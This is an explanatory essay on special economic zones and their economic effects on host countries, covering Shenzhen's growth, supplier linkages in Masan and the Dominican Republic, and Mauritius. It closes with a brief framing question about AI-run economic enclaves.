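# Special economic zones that outgrew and transformed their host economies, and what they suggest about AI-run enclaves

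## What special economic zones are and what can become of them

A special economic zone is an area within a country where the rules on business, tax, trade or labour differ from those in the rest of the country. A government marks out the area, lifts some of its requirements there, usually supplies roads and electricity, and waits for firms to move in. The host, meaning the economy and state around the zone, grants these privileges and can withdraw them.

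Traders have used free ports for centuries to store and re-export goods with little interference from local officials. Most accounts date the modern zone to Shannon, Ireland, in 1959. Over the following decades, governments in Asia and Latin America adopted the idea as they shifted from protecting their own manufacturers to selling abroad, and the results varied enormously. In *Special Economic Zones*, a World Bank note on lessons from zone programmes, Farole (2011) points out that the term can suggest a fenced estate of garment factories, the metropolis of Shenzhen or the port of Dubai, depending on whom you ask. All three are accurate pictures, so general statements about zones are hard to trust.

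### What a host suspends

Customs rules treat a factory in a special economic zone as if it were abroad. If the factory sews shirts from foreign cloth, it pays no duty on the cloth, provided it exports most or all of the shirts. Bost, in *Special economic zones* (2019), puts the usual requirement at 80 to 100 per cent of output. If the factory sells some shirts inside the country, it pays the duty that an importer of finished shirts would pay.

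Tax relief is about as common in zone laws as a special customs regime. *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter in the 2019 World Investment Report from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, covers 127 zone laws. Of these, 98 offer tax incentives, often a holiday of five to ten years, and 94 set up a special customs regime. Other exemptions vary more from country to country. Some hosts relax their limits on foreign ownership. Nigeria's law removes restrictions on hiring foreign staff, South Korea's allows firms cheap or rent-free land, and Turkmenistan's guarantees that later changes in regulation will not hurt investors.

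Labour rules are the most disputed feature of zones. UNCTAD describes insecure contracts, discouragement of unions, and weak inspection even in zones where national safety law formally applies. It also cites studies that found zones provided formal jobs and higher wages than the surrounding economy. According to Bost, governments keep inventing new terms for zones partly because zones earned a bad reputation in the 1970s and 1980s. He counted 82 terms in 2019.

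In return, some host countries set conditions for firms in their zones. Nepal and Gabon require firms to export at least 75 per cent of what they produce in a zone. Djibouti wants local people to make up 70 per cent of a firm's staff after five years, and Ethiopia requires firms to train Ethiopians to replace their foreign professionals. Only 38 per cent of the laws that UNCTAD examined set such conditions.

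The exemptions a zone offers are a poor guide to what attracts firms. Farole reports that, across countries, reliable infrastructure had a significant effect on the success of zones, while incentives had no measurable effect. Bangladesh's incentives were fairly modest by world standards, but its zones drew garment makers with cheap labour, serviced land and a relatively dependable power supply, in a country where firms could not count on having electricity.

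### Why in one place only

If lower taxes and quick permits help firms, a government could offer them everywhere. There are several reasons why it might not.

Zones save governments money on infrastructure, because running roads, water and power to a single site costs far less than doing so for a whole country, and private developers often pay for much of what lies inside the fence. According to UNCTAD, the larger cost is usually the tax the host forgoes, which policymakers rarely worry about when they decide to create a zone. Zones also help governments compete for export manufacturers, which can choose between countries. A government that wants them may feel obliged to match its neighbours' concessions, and confining those concessions to a zone lets it keep taxing everyone else.

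The most interesting reason for creating a zone is political. National reform provokes opposition, and a weak administration may be unable to carry it out. A zone lets the government try the new rules on a small scale, where established firms and ministries have less to lose. Farole lists using zones as laboratories as one of four common aims, alongside attracting foreign investment, relieving unemployment and supporting a wider programme of reform.

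These aims are hard to reconcile. A government that wants foreign factories without disturbing its protected industries needs a strong barrier around the zone, while one that hopes to change the country needs the barrier to let things through eventually. Farole regards integration with the domestic economy as the key to structural change, but he thinks a zone's separateness can be what makes it succeed where reform is politically sensitive. Most of the disagreement about zones is over how long the barrier should stay in place, and for what.

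### Kinds of zone

China's government uses the term "special economic zone" only for five very large zones, while UNCTAD and the World Bank use it for the full range of zone types. The broad sense is more useful for comparing countries. The table follows the scheme in the World Bank volume *Special Economic Zones* (Farole and Akinci 2011), but separates free ports from the large Chinese zones, which that scheme groups together.

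| Type | Typical size | What goes on inside | Where the output goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade zone | Under 50 hectares | Storage, transhipment and re-export | Host and foreign markets | Colón, Panama |
| Export processing zone | Under 100 hectares | Manufacturing, some services | Mostly abroad | Zones in Bangladesh |
| Free port | Over 1,000 hectares | Trade, tourism, shops, housing | Zone, host and foreign markets | Aqaba, Jordan |
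| City-sized zone | Over 1,000 hectares, sometimes hundreds of square kilometres | A whole urban economy, with trials of reform | Zone, host and foreign markets | Shenzhen, China |

Firms in an export processing zone, like the shirt factory above, import their inputs duty-free and must export most of what they make. The zone normally has a fence and few gates so that customs officers can check what goes in and out. The average zone worldwide covers about one square kilometre.

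Chinese-style special economic zones have residents and rely on the ordinary infrastructure of a city or province. According to UNCTAD, their original purpose was to pilot reforms. They can also contain smaller zones with their own customs privileges. Free ports are similar in size and also have residents, but they focus on commerce and need not be part of a reform programme. UNCTAD also uses "freeport" for the tax-free warehouses in Geneva and Luxembourg where owners store paintings and jewellery.

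Zones also differ in who governs them. UNCTAD cites estimates that private companies had developed 62 per cent of the zones in developing and transition countries by 2008, up from 25 per cent in the 1980s. In Georgia, Serbia and Uruguay, a private developer picks the tenants and settles rents and fees by contract, while the public zone authority keeps a few strictly defined powers. These developers are still landlords working under the state's rules. In fully privately governed zones, which some advocates call charter cities, the zone's own administration also makes much of the commercial and civil law.

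A zone's boundary is the full set of legal, customs, migration, tax and physical barriers between it and its host. An enclave is a productive area or sector with few economic ties to the economy around it. Barriers and economic ties vary independently. A zone with strong barriers may buy most of its supplies from local firms, and a mine with no special legal status may buy only food locally.

A zone's boundary can separate firms by legal status rather than by location. In 2018 Mexico had 6,181 maquiladoras, which are factories that hold zone privileges wherever they are located. Mauritius likewise never tied its export processing zone to a particular piece of land.

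### How many there are

UNCTAD counted 5,383 zones in 147 economies in 2019, with at least 500 more planned. China had 2,543, the Philippines 528, India 373 and the United States 262. UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still relies on the 2019 estimate. UNCTAD's 2022 news item *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* gives a larger number, 7,000, for the zones that the alliance's member bodies represent. One of those bodies is an association of science parks, most of which have no special legal regime, so the difference is not evidence of growth since 2019.

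Even the careful count depends heavily on how a zone is defined. Bost, who advised UNCTAD on its chapter, counts only free zones, which form a separate customs territory, and finds 2,296. China accounts for more than three quarters of the difference between the two totals, because only 135 of its zones meet his definition. Most of its other zones produce for the Chinese market. The UNCTAD total also includes every zone established by law, including some that have been nearly empty for decades.

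Growth over time is harder to measure because earlier surveys used other definitions, but the number of zones has clearly risen. Farole notes that the International Labour Organization's database listed 176 zones in 47 countries in 1986 and 3,500 in 130 countries in 2006. Governments created zones without proof that they help the wider economy. UNCTAD says that benefits outside the zones have often been hard to detect, even when the zones brought in investment and jobs.

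### What can become of a zone

Some zones fail, either because no firms come or because the state gives up on them. Ukraine abandoned its zones in 2005 because it could not stop tax evasion and smuggling through them. Among zones that do take hold, three outcomes are worth distinguishing.

**Containment** means that a zone persists but changes little outside its boundary. Kaesong, the free zone between South and North Korea, is an extreme example. A contained zone can still succeed commercially, filling its factories and paying decent wages for decades while firms outside it carry on as before.

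In **absorption**, the difference between zone and host disappears because the rules converge or the host catches up. Shannon now has the same tax incentives and regulations as the rest of Ireland, though firms still go there. Poland instead extended its zones' tax advantages to qualifying investors anywhere in the country in 2018.

**Transformation** is a lasting change in the host's production or institutions that the zone helped to cause. It can be economic, where the host starts to make different things or to make them differently. Farole credits the Dominican Republic's zones with more than 100,000 manufacturing jobs and a marked shift away from dependence on agriculture. Transformation can also be institutional, where the host changes its laws or how it governs. China is the standard example, since its leaders tested market reforms in zones such as Shenzhen and then gradually introduced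 them elsewhere.

The words "helped to cause" matter most in that definition. A country may industrialise while it has zones without industrialising because of them, and a reform that appears first in a zone might have reached the whole country anyway. Claims of transformation therefore need evidence about what would have happened without the zone, while claims of containment need much less evidence, which is one reason to expect them to be better supported.

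The outcomes can also overlap. When a host adopts a zone's rules for the whole country, the zone is no longer distinct and the host has changed, so absorption and institutional transformation happen together. But a zone may be absorbed without transforming its host if outside pressure forces the host to cancel the zone's tax privileges.

A zone can also pass through several of these conditions in turn. Honduras's public zone programme stagnated until a change in the law let in private developers, and then it attracted garment makers on a large scale. In Mauritius the export processing zone was a pillar of national development strategy and helped bring about economic and political reform. In 2018 the government removed the corporate tax exemption for exports of goods, which was part of what had set exporters apart. Success can also take years, so someone who judged the zones of China, Malaysia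 or Bangladesh after four years would probably have called them failures. Farole finds that even the zones of China and Malaysia needed at least five to ten years to gather momentum, and Bangladesh's programme, which began in the early 1980s, drew large investment only in the early 1990s.

### The AI-run enclave

An AI-run enclave is an area or sector in which AI systems, rather than people, direct most production and investment. It might be a district of automated factories under a special law, or a sector spread across a country, as the maquiladoras are, and bounded by licences and liability rules. If such an enclave grows much faster than the human-run businesses around it, what determines whether it stays within its boundary or reshapes them?

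Special economic zones are the closest case of a state deliberately creating a faster-growing economy within its own borders. Their history offers some evidence on how rapid growth inside a boundary affects those outside it, and on whether hosts manage to keep the boundary where they first drew it.

The three outcomes also apply to an AI-run enclave, but the host may have to catch up in a different way. A host catches up with an ordinary zone when its own firms and workers become about as productive as those inside. People who run firms beside an AI-run enclave might catch up only by handing their own decisions to AI systems too. The enclave and host would then no longer differ, which meets the definition of absorption, but little of the human-run economy would be left.

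## How large a zone can grow relative to its host

A zone can outgrow its host by growing faster, by making up a large share of the host's economy, or by spreading past the boundary that the government first drew. Shenzhen grew faster than the rest of China for decades and spread far past its original boundary, but in 2025 it still produced less than 3 per cent of the country's output.

### The arithmetic of a growing share

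Suppose a zone starts with a share *s* of total output, which leaves 1 − *s* for the rest of the host. The zone grows at a continuous rate *g* and the rest of the host at *h*. After *t* years the zone produces *s*·e^(*gt*) and the rest produces (1 − *s*)·e^(*ht*). The zone makes up half the total when these two amounts are equal. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

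*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g* − *h*)

The time a zone needs to reach half of national output is inversely proportional to the gap between its growth rate and the rest of the country's, but depends only on the logarithm of its starting share. A confidential paper in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1986) put Shenzhen's industrial output in 1984 at 1.8 billion yuan, nearly thirty times the 1979 figure. China's total was 701.5 billion, so the zone's share was about 0.26 per cent. Industrial output is narrower than GDP, but it is an adequate starting point here. If the zone had then kept growing ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of China, it would have needed 60 years to reach half, or 30 years with a gap of twenty points. Starting ten times larger, with the gap still at ten points, would have cut the time only from 60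 years to 36.

All of this assumes that the gap lasts, but in practice it shrinks. Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen, shows this best. *广东经济特区成立 40 周年发展成就* (Zhang, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an official review of the first forty years of Guangdong's zones, gives output and exports for each zone city. The shares below are calculated from its figures at current prices. The last column gives the average *g* − *h* implied by the change in output share since the row above.

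| Year | Shenzhen's share of Guangdong's GDP | Share of Guangdong's exports | Growth gap, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.1% | 0.5% | |
| 1990 | 11.0% | 37% | 24 |
| 2000 | 20.5% | 38% | 7 |
| 2010 | 21.9% | 45% | 1 |
| 2019 | 25.0% | 39% | 2 |

Shenzhen's share of Guangdong's output had reached a quarter by 2019. It would have reached half by 1999 if it had kept growing at its 1980s pace. At the pace of the last nine years in the table, it would need nearly sixty more years to reach half.

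A zone can dominate one activity, such as exporting, long before it makes up a large part of its host's economy. By 1990 Shenzhen accounted for more than a third of Guangdong's exports but only a ninth of its output.

### Where Shenzhen started

Popular accounts of Shenzhen usually begin with a fishing village. Such a village appears in *The Story of Shenzhen* (2019), a book from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, and in Long (2025), *GDP增长超1万倍!“数”看深圳经济45年跨越式增长*, an article for the zone's 45th anniversary. The Shenzhen government helped pay for the book.

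Shenzhen's statistics cover the whole of the former Bao'an County, which the authorities turned into a city in 1979. The zone, set up in 1980, occupied only part of it. Zhang and colleagues put the city's output in 1980 at 270 million yuan, or 835 yuan per head, which implies a population of about 323,000. Their comparisons with 2019 imply that the city also had roughly 330 schools and 64,000 pupils in 1980. Agriculture, including fishing, made up 29 per cent of output, and output per head was already 74 per cent above the provincial average. The population is sometimes given as 30,000, but that figure probably refers to the market town of Shenzhen alone.

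The county was poor by later standards, but it had a working economy and a railway to Hong Kong. The famous growth figures all start from the county's output, so they don't measure growth from a village.

### How Shenzhen grew

Long celebrates a more than ten-thousandfold rise in Shenzhen's output between 1980 and 2024. Much of that rise is inflation. At constant prices, according to Zhang and colleagues, output in 2019 was 1,519 times its 1980 level, an average growth rate of 20.7 per cent a year. Growth was fastest in the first years. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1989) reports that industrial output rose by 77 per cent a year in money terms from 1979 to 1987. This growth started from a very small base, and in 1984 Shanghai's industry still produced about forty times as much as the Shenzhen zone's.

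About half of the long-run growth came from having more people. Output per head grew by 9.8 per cent a year, so population growth of about 10 per cent a year must account for the rest. Population probably contributed more than this, because the 2019 figures imply about 13 million residents, but the 2020 census found 17.56 million, and the city then revised its earlier counts.

Caixin's *Shenzhen Defies China's Demographic Slump With Continued Population Growth* (2026) reports that Shenzhen had 18.25 million residents at the end of 2025. The city had gained 259,000 in a year, more than any other major Chinese city that had released its figures when the article was published. China registers every household in a particular place, and many people who move for work keep their old registration. Of Shenzhen's 17.99 million residents in 2024, only 7.24 million had local registration, according to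 the city statistics bureau's *2024 年深圳市社会性别统计报告* (2025). The other 60 per cent were officially migrants. Migration therefore let the factories keep hiring long after they had run out of workers from the old county.

Shenzhen's first factories depended heavily on Hong Kong. Firms there had foreign customers, capital and manufacturing experience, but land and labour were expensive. Both were cheap across the border, and the zone's rules let foreign firms use them. Zhang and colleagues describe the arrangement by its Chinese nickname, "front shop, back factory". Hong Kong dealt with customers and Shenzhen made the goods. Shenzhen's exports rose from 11 million dollars in 1980 to 8.2 billion in 1990. More industry moved over from Hong Kong after 1992, and Shenzhen built up electronics, finance and logistics.

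Annual foreign investment in the three Guangdong zone cities, Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou, grew from about 29 million dollars in 1980 to 10.3 billion in 2019. Over that period they received 150 billion dollars, almost a third of the provincial total. Such investment is now small relative to Shenzhen's economy. IPIM's *Shenzhen*, a profile from Macao's investment promotion institute, puts direct investment in 2024 at 44 billion yuan, about 1.2 per cent of the city's GDP. This figure is only a rough guide, because the same profile gives a trade total that is far too low.

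Shenzhen also outgrew its boundary. The original zone covered only the southern districts, behind an internal fence, but the city's economy grew on both sides of it. In 2010 China's central government extended the zone to the whole city, making it four or five times as large. The city now covers 1,997 square kilometres, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Of the 7.24 million people with local registration in 2024, slightly more than half lived outside the four districts that made up the old zone. Figures for "the zone" before and after 2010 therefore cover different areas, so city figures are safer for long comparisons.

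### A small part of a large country

In 2025 Shenzhen produced about 2.8 per cent of China's GDP with 1.3 per cent of the country's population. Its GDP was 3.873 trillion yuan (Shenzhen Daily, *Shenzhen's GDP hits ¥3.87T in 2025, up 5.5%*, 2026), and China's was 140.19 trillion (National Bureau of Statistics, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*, 2026).

Shenzhen grew by 5.5 per cent that year and China by 5.0 per cent. If that gap lasted, the city would need about 280 years to reach a tenth of China's output and about 700 to reach half. These figures are not forecasts, since a small change in the gap moves them by centuries. They do show that a lead of half a percentage point raises a city's share of output very slowly when that share starts below 3 per cent.

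The number of people a zone can house also limits its growth. Shenzhen produces a little over twice as much per person as the rest of China. At that ratio, it would have to house about 445 million people to produce half the country's output. A zone that relies on human workers can dominate its host's economy only by taking in a large part of the host's population or by becoming many times more productive than the rest of the country.

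Shenzhen, the standard example of a zone that transformed its host, never became a large part of China, so its size cannot explain its influence. In 2025 it directly contributed only about 0.15 of the 5.0 percentage points by which China's economy grew. If Shenzhen changed the country, it did so mainly through changes elsewhere, for instance when other places traded with it or copied its reforms.

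Observers in the 1980s had already noticed how small the zones were. The 1986 Foreign and Commonwealth Office paper reported that Chinese analysts had begun to accept that the zones could not be a model for the whole country. They were "little more than an experiment from which valuable experience can be drawn". This was a modest verdict, but an experiment can matter a great deal if others act on the result.

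A zone's size matters more when its host is smaller. Shenzhen produces a quarter of Guangdong's output and accounted for about 30 per cent of the province's tax and other budget revenue in 2019, so the provincial government can hardly ignore it. If a zone of Shenzhen's size were in a country of a few million people, the national government could hardly ignore it either.

### Four zones with similar privileges

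China began with four special economic zones: Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou in Guangdong, and Xiamen in Fujian. Their privileges were broadly similar, so comparing the zones helps show how much the privileges alone could do. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for the three Guangdong cities.

| | Shenzhen | Zhuhai | Shantou |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 1980, million yuan | 270 | 261 | 1,079 |
| GDP in 2019, billion yuan | 2,693 | 344 | 269 |
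| Average real growth a year | 20.7% | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| GDP per head in 1980, yuan | 835 | 720 | 366 |
| GDP per head in 2019, yuan | 203,489 | 175,533 | 47,669 |
| Exports in 1980, million dollars | 11 | 13 | 251 |
| Exports in 2019, billion dollars | 242.2 | 24.0 | 6.7 |

Shenzhen and Zhuhai started at almost the same size. Both became rich, but by 2019 Shenzhen's economy was nearly eight times as large as Zhuhai's. Almost all of the difference came from population, which grew about fortyfold in Shenzhen and about fivefold in Zhuhai, according to the figures behind the table. Shenzhen's output per head was only 16 per cent higher.

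Geography is the obvious explanation for the difference between Shenzhen and Zhuhai. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, which had a lot of manufacturing to move, while Zhuhai borders Macau, which is much smaller. Policy may also have played a part. Zhang and colleagues say that Zhuhai's early strategy laid the foundation for a seaside garden city, a plan that seems less suited to taking in millions of factory workers.

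Shantou's record is harder to reconcile with the view that zone privileges drove growth. In 1980 it had four times Shenzhen's output and exported more than twenty times as much. It also had close ties to Chinese families abroad, which the government hoped would bring investment. Yet over the next four decades it grew at about the same rate as Guangdong as a whole, and its output per head fell from about three quarters of the provincial average to about half.

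Xiamen, which faces Taiwan, grew into a prosperous port but remained far smaller than Shenzhen.

Four cases are too few to establish what caused the differences in growth. Shenzhen had the richest neighbour, but it was also the largest of the original zones and received a great deal of attention from national leaders. Still, if the privileges alone had been enough, Shantou should have grown faster than the rest of Guangdong. It seems more likely that the privileges allowed growth where there was another source for it, such as a nearby city full of firms looking for cheaper sites.

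### What slows a zone

Shenzhen's growth has slowed. China Daily's *Shenzhen leads major cities with 5.5% GDP growth on tech edge* (2026) reports an average of 5.5 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, the highest among China's four largest cities but far below the earlier 20 per cent. Part of the fall reflects slower growth across China. Changes in the zone's share of the economy depend on the gap between its growth rate and China's, and in Guangdong most of that gap had closed by 2000.

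Land is the first constraint on a zone's growth. Once firms have filled the cheap sites, each new factory has to compete with offices and housing for the remaining land. UN-Habitat describes rapidly rising land prices in Shenzhen between 2003 and 2013. Zhang and colleagues also list traffic jams, expensive homes, pollution and long commutes. A government can relieve the shortage by extending the zone, as China did in Shenzhen in 2010, but the new land fills up as well.

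Wages in a growing zone eventually rise too. Migrants keep them down while there are plenty of them, but migrants need somewhere to live, and employers eventually have to pay enough to cover the rent. In 2019 the average disposable income of Shenzhen's residents was 1.6 times the average for Guangdong. Higher wages benefit residents, but they give a firm that came for cheap labour a reason to build its next plant further inland, especially once the roads and business rules there are good enough.

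The city can keep growing if its industries change. UN-Habitat divides Shenzhen's history into four stages, from labour-intensive factories before 1992 to growth led by innovation after 2013. Firms that design electronics or arrange finance can afford rents that a shirt factory cannot. In the three Guangdong zone cities together, industry and construction peaked at 53.6 per cent of output in 2005 and had fallen to 40.3 per cent by 2019, as services took a larger share.

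Some of the manufacturing growth seems to have gone to the rest of Guangdong instead. Between 2010 and 2019 exports from Shenzhen, which had become known for export manufacturing, rose by about 19 per cent, while those from the rest of the province rose by about 55 per cent. This does not prove that factories left the city, since firms elsewhere in Guangdong may simply have expanded.

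## What a zone buys from its host, sells to it and teaches it

A zone with as small a share of its country's economy as Shenzhen can change that country only through its dealings with people and firms outside. Economists call these ties linkages, a term Albert Hirschman popularized with *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). Hirschman wanted to know which industries would lead to others. A shirt factory that orders cloth creates a backward linkage if it gives someone nearby a reason to open a weaving mill. In a forward linkage, the mill comes first, and its cheap cloth gives someone a reason to start making shirts.

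Hirschman later extended the idea to the income that an industry pays out. Zone workers spend their wages in local shops (a wage linkage), and zone firms pay taxes that the government can spend elsewhere (a tax linkage). A skill linkage forms when people learn something by working in a zone, or by supplying it, and then use it outside.

A zone's customs rules discourage its firms from buying from the host economy (backward linkages) and selling to it (forward linkages). The host's tariff gives a local textile mill no advantage in selling to zone shirtmakers, and it makes their shirts more expensive in the host's market. Wages and skills pass from the zone to the host more easily.

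### What a zone is worth to its host

In the 1980s the economist Peter Warr developed a way to add up these ties for export processing zones. His starting point is that machines can move between countries more easily than workers. A foreign firm brings its equipment to a country with cheap labour, uses local workers to make its product and ships the product out. In *The potential for export processing zones* (1993), Warr calls this an indirect form of labour export. The zone brings capital to a country's workers instead of sending them to where the capital is, such as the Middle East.

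It follows that a zone's exports say little about its value. If a factory imports 80 dollars' worth of components and exports a radio for 100 dollars, most of that 100 never belonged to the host, and the profit goes to the foreign owner. The host gains only where it receives more for something than it gives up. In simplified form, its gain in a year is:

*B* = *L*(*w* − *a*) + *πF* + (*p* − *c*)*M* + *T* − *S* − *K*

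Here *L* is the number of workers, *w* their wage and *a* what they would have earned without the zone. *F* is the foreign currency that firms exchange for local money to pay their bills, and *π* is the extra value of that currency to the country when the official exchange rate undervalues it. *M* is the quantity of local materials that firms buy, *p* their price and *c* what it costs the country to make them. *T* is tax, *S* is subsidy, and *K* is the yearly cost of infrastructure and administration.

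Suppose a zone employs 20,000 people at 1,000 dollars a year who would otherwise have earned 700, a gain of 6 million dollars. The firms also spend 10 million on local materials that cost 9 million to make, which adds 1 million. To pay for the wages and materials, they change 30 million dollars into local currency. If foreign currency is worth 10 per cent more than the official rate, the country gains another 3 million, bringing the total to 10 million. If the port, roads and staff cost 8 million a year, the country is 2 million better off. If the government also gives the firms cheap loans that cost it 4 million a year, the country loses 2 million a year.

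Something like this happened at Bataan, the first and largest zone in the Philippines. The government chose an isolated site to spread industry to the regions, so it had to build almost everything there. Warr (1984), in *Export Promotion Via Industrial Enclaves*, found gains from employment and foreign exchange, but the infrastructure cost more than those gains were worth. The foreign firms didn't bring much capital either. They financed over 90 per cent of their investment with government-guaranteed loans from inside the Philippines, at interest rates the government held down.

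Warr judged that the zones in South Korea and Malaysia did better, giving acceptable returns as public investments, and that Malaysia had built its zones fairly cheaply. The benefits of Indonesia's zone also exceeded its costs. In all these countries, most of the benefit came from wages and foreign exchange. Tax contributed little, whether or not a country offered tax holidays. The Philippines offered deductions instead, and some firms there reported losses every year for more than a decade while they expanded. A firm can do this by overpaying its parent company for components, so that the profit appears in another country.

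Warr (1989), in *Export Processing Zones*, defines the zones as economic enclaves that manufacture for export under something close to free trade. He also thought they had few ties to the surrounding economy. Zone firms bought few local materials, and suppliers seldom learned much from making what they did buy. He saw value in training local middle managers and in letting local businesspeople watch competitive factories at work. But hard evidence on either was scarce, and the officials who ran the zones generally thought such benefits had fallen short of early hopes.

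Warr held the host's other policies constant, so a good return shows only that a zone was better than no zone, not that it was better than reforming the whole economy. The wage gain also shrinks as the host develops. In *An Overview of Export Processing Zones*, Jayanthakumaran (2002) surveyed studies of this type in Asia and concluded that interest in zones tends to fade as the gap between zone wages and what workers could earn elsewhere narrows. On this account, a zone helps its host most while the host is poor, unless the zone has built up other linkages by the time labour becomes scarce.

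### Masan and Kaohsiung

The Korean zone at Masan, a port on the south coast, is the usual example of a zone that did build links with local suppliers. *Export Processing Zones in Transition* (1988), by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, has unusually full figures for it. In 1971, when the zone began operating, its firms obtained 3.3 per cent of their materials and parts in Korea. The share rose to 24.4 per cent by 1975 and to about a third by 1979, where it stayed.

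These figures include purchases from other firms in the zone, many of them foreign. In 1985 suppliers outside the zone provided only 12.9 per cent of materials. Their share had been higher in 1977, when firms bought a third of their materials in Korea and less than a tenth from one another, so Korean firms outside the zone must have supplied more than 23 per cent. A year later the outside share had fallen to about 12 per cent. UNIDO could not explain the drop but suggested that one or more Korean suppliers might have moved into the zone. If so, the orders still went to Korean firms, but less of the work was done outside the zone.

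The next table shows where each 100 dollars of Masan's output went in 1985, from the same study.

| Use | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Imported materials | 46.0 |
| Services | 18.3 |
| Materials from other zone firms | 13.2 |
| Wages | 9.9 |
| Materials from Korean firms outside the zone | 8.8 |
| Profits and rents | 3.8 |

Masan's firms sold only 0.6 per cent of their output inside Korea, though they could sell the equivalent of up to 30 per cent of their previous year's exports there. A garment maker told UNIDO's interviewers that it had no interest in the Korean market because the tariff would make its clothes too expensive.

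Subcontracting was a more substantial tie. In the early 1970s Masan's firms had more export orders than they could fill, so they began sending simple work to workshops outside the zone. The government changed the law in 1973 to regulate the practice, at first allowing firms to send out up to 30 per cent of the manufacturing process by cost. By 1985, 193 subcontractors had about 7,500 workers on zone orders, equal to a quarter of the zone's own workforce. Most had fewer than 50 employees. About a third were in Masan city, and the rest were spread around the country.

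Wages are harder to judge. In 1974 the average zone worker earned 16 per cent more than the average in Korean manufacturing, but by 1985 she earned about a quarter less. Women made up 77 per cent of the zone's workers, compared with 39 per cent nationally. Korean employers paid women much less than men, so the national average is a poor guide to what Masan's workers could have earned elsewhere, which is the comparison Warr's method requires.

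Researchers disagree about what Masan taught Korea. Value added per worker in the zone in 1982 was only 29 per cent of the average for Korean manufacturing, which suggests simple assembly with little to pass on. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Dynamic Linkages and Technology Spillover from Korea's Masan Free Export Zone*, O'Flaherty (2008) argues that Warr counted only income earned directly in the zone and missed the subcontractors and a large transfer of technology through training and the movement of skilled workers. He draws on newspaper articles from the zone administration's archive that earlier researchers had not used.

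O'Flaherty is right that the subcontractors should be counted, but under Warr's method they add only the amount by which their workers' pay exceeds what those workers would otherwise have earned. O'Flaherty's evidence on technology calls for more caution because it comes from an archive kept by the zone's own managers, which probably contains more successes than failures.

Taiwan's zone at Kaohsiung opened in 1966 and had 57,000 workers by 1972. Taiwanese suppliers' share of its orders started very low but grew over the following decade. Foreign companies in Taiwan's zones sent home only 38 per cent of their net profits in the late 1970s. Taiwan, like Korea, had many small manufacturers that were improving quickly for reasons that had little to do with the zone.

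### The Dominican Republic and Mexico

The Dominican Republic is a good comparison with Korea because both opened their first zone at about the same time and level of income. Schrank (2001), in *Export Processing Zones*, puts income per head in 1969 at 519 dollars in the Dominican Republic and 518 in Korea. By the late 1990s the Dominican Republic had more than 40 zones with about 500 firms, but they still bought almost nothing from the rest of the country.

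The exact share of materials bought locally is uncertain. Schrank cites an official figure of 0.01 per cent, but the amounts in his footnote, about 13 million dollars of local purchases in 1997 against 2,439 million of imports, give roughly half of one per cent. He also repeats a claim that Korea's zones were buying almost 200 million dollars of local goods a month in the late 1980s. Masan's entire output in 1985 was 810 million dollars, so the 200 million probably covers a year rather than a month. Even with both corrections, Korea's zones bought far more locally.

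| Zone or country | Share of materials bought from local firms |
|---|---|
| Masan, 1985 | 12.9% |
| Katunayake, Sri Lanka, 1978–85 | 4.9% |
| Mactan, Philippines, 1981–85 | 4.1% |
| All zones in Malaysia, 1980–82 | 2.9% |
| Baguio, Philippines, 1981–85 | 0.6% |
| Dominican Republic, 1997 | about 0.5% |

The Asian figures come from UNIDO. Those for Sri Lanka and the Philippines may include some purchases between zone firms, and the Dominican figure includes machinery. Even so, Masan's 12.9 per cent looks high beside the others.

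A deliberate attempt to create linkages in the Dominican Republic fell far short of its targets. In the late 1980s the American aid agency, USAID, started a programme to help local manufacturers sell to the zones. Its studies had found plenty of demand for textiles, plastic parts, metal stamping and tools. The agency hoped for 40 suppliers and 80 million dollars of sales, but had only 12 suppliers and 4 million dollars when it cancelled the programme in 1993. The suppliers it did find typically sold products such as cardboard boxes or rubber bands.

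Many of the industries the zones needed as suppliers did not exist in the Dominican Republic. Those that did exist often charged too much, made goods of too low a quality or could not make enough of them. Some owners also had no interest in selling to the zones, because they were making comfortable profits in a protected home market.

Schrank traces all of this to the size of the market. Korea had enough customers for several firms to grow large behind tariffs while competing with one another. That competition made them good enough to supply an exporter. The Dominican Republic, with 8 million people and very unequal incomes, had room for only a few firms, which faced little competition. He thinks the usual account, that Korea had a capable government and the Dominican Republic a predatory one, doesn't explain why Korea's protected firms improved and the Dominican ones did not.

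Mexico doesn't fit this view well. It has about twice as many people as Korea and a long industrial history, yet in the 1990s its maquiladoras typically bought only 2 or 3 per cent of their materials from Mexican suppliers. This is partly because of geography, since a factory in Tijuana can get parts by truck from California. American customs rules also contributed. For decades, when a product assembled abroad contained American components, the United States charged duty only on the value added outside the country. A maquiladora that replaced a Texan part with a Mexican one could therefore raise the duty on its exports to the United States.

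A zone that buys almost nothing from local suppliers can still contribute a lot to its host through wages, as the jobs in the Dominican zones show.

### Mauritius

Mauritius, an island of about a million people in the Indian Ocean, went furthest in this direction. Factories could hold zone status anywhere on the island, so workers did not have to move to a fenced estate. By about 1990 zone firms employed some 90,000 people, mostly women, many of whom had not had a paid job before. In Warr's terms, the gain from each job was high because these workers would have earned little otherwise. *Welfare impact of export processing zones on a small island economy*, an Australian National University working paper, found a large net benefit and attributed export growth mainly to tariff exemptions and low wages.

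Dani Rodrik's explanation, in *The New Global Economy and Developing Countries* (1999), is partly political. Mauritius had protected industries whose owners and mostly male workers would have fought free trade. The zone let new exporters profit while leaving that protection in place. Because it hired mainly women, it also did not compete for the protected firms' workers or drive up their wages.

In *Who Can Explain the Mauritian Miracle*, a 2001 IMF working paper, Arvind Subramanian and Devesh Roy accept that the zone mattered but doubt that it was enough. Many African countries created zones and got little from them. Subramanian and Roy point to Mauritius's access to rich markets. Europe bought its sugar at well above the world price, and quotas on clothing from Asian competitors gave Mauritian garments an opening in Europe and America. They also stress the quality of the island's institutions,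 which allowed the government to run the zone honestly and share out the gains.

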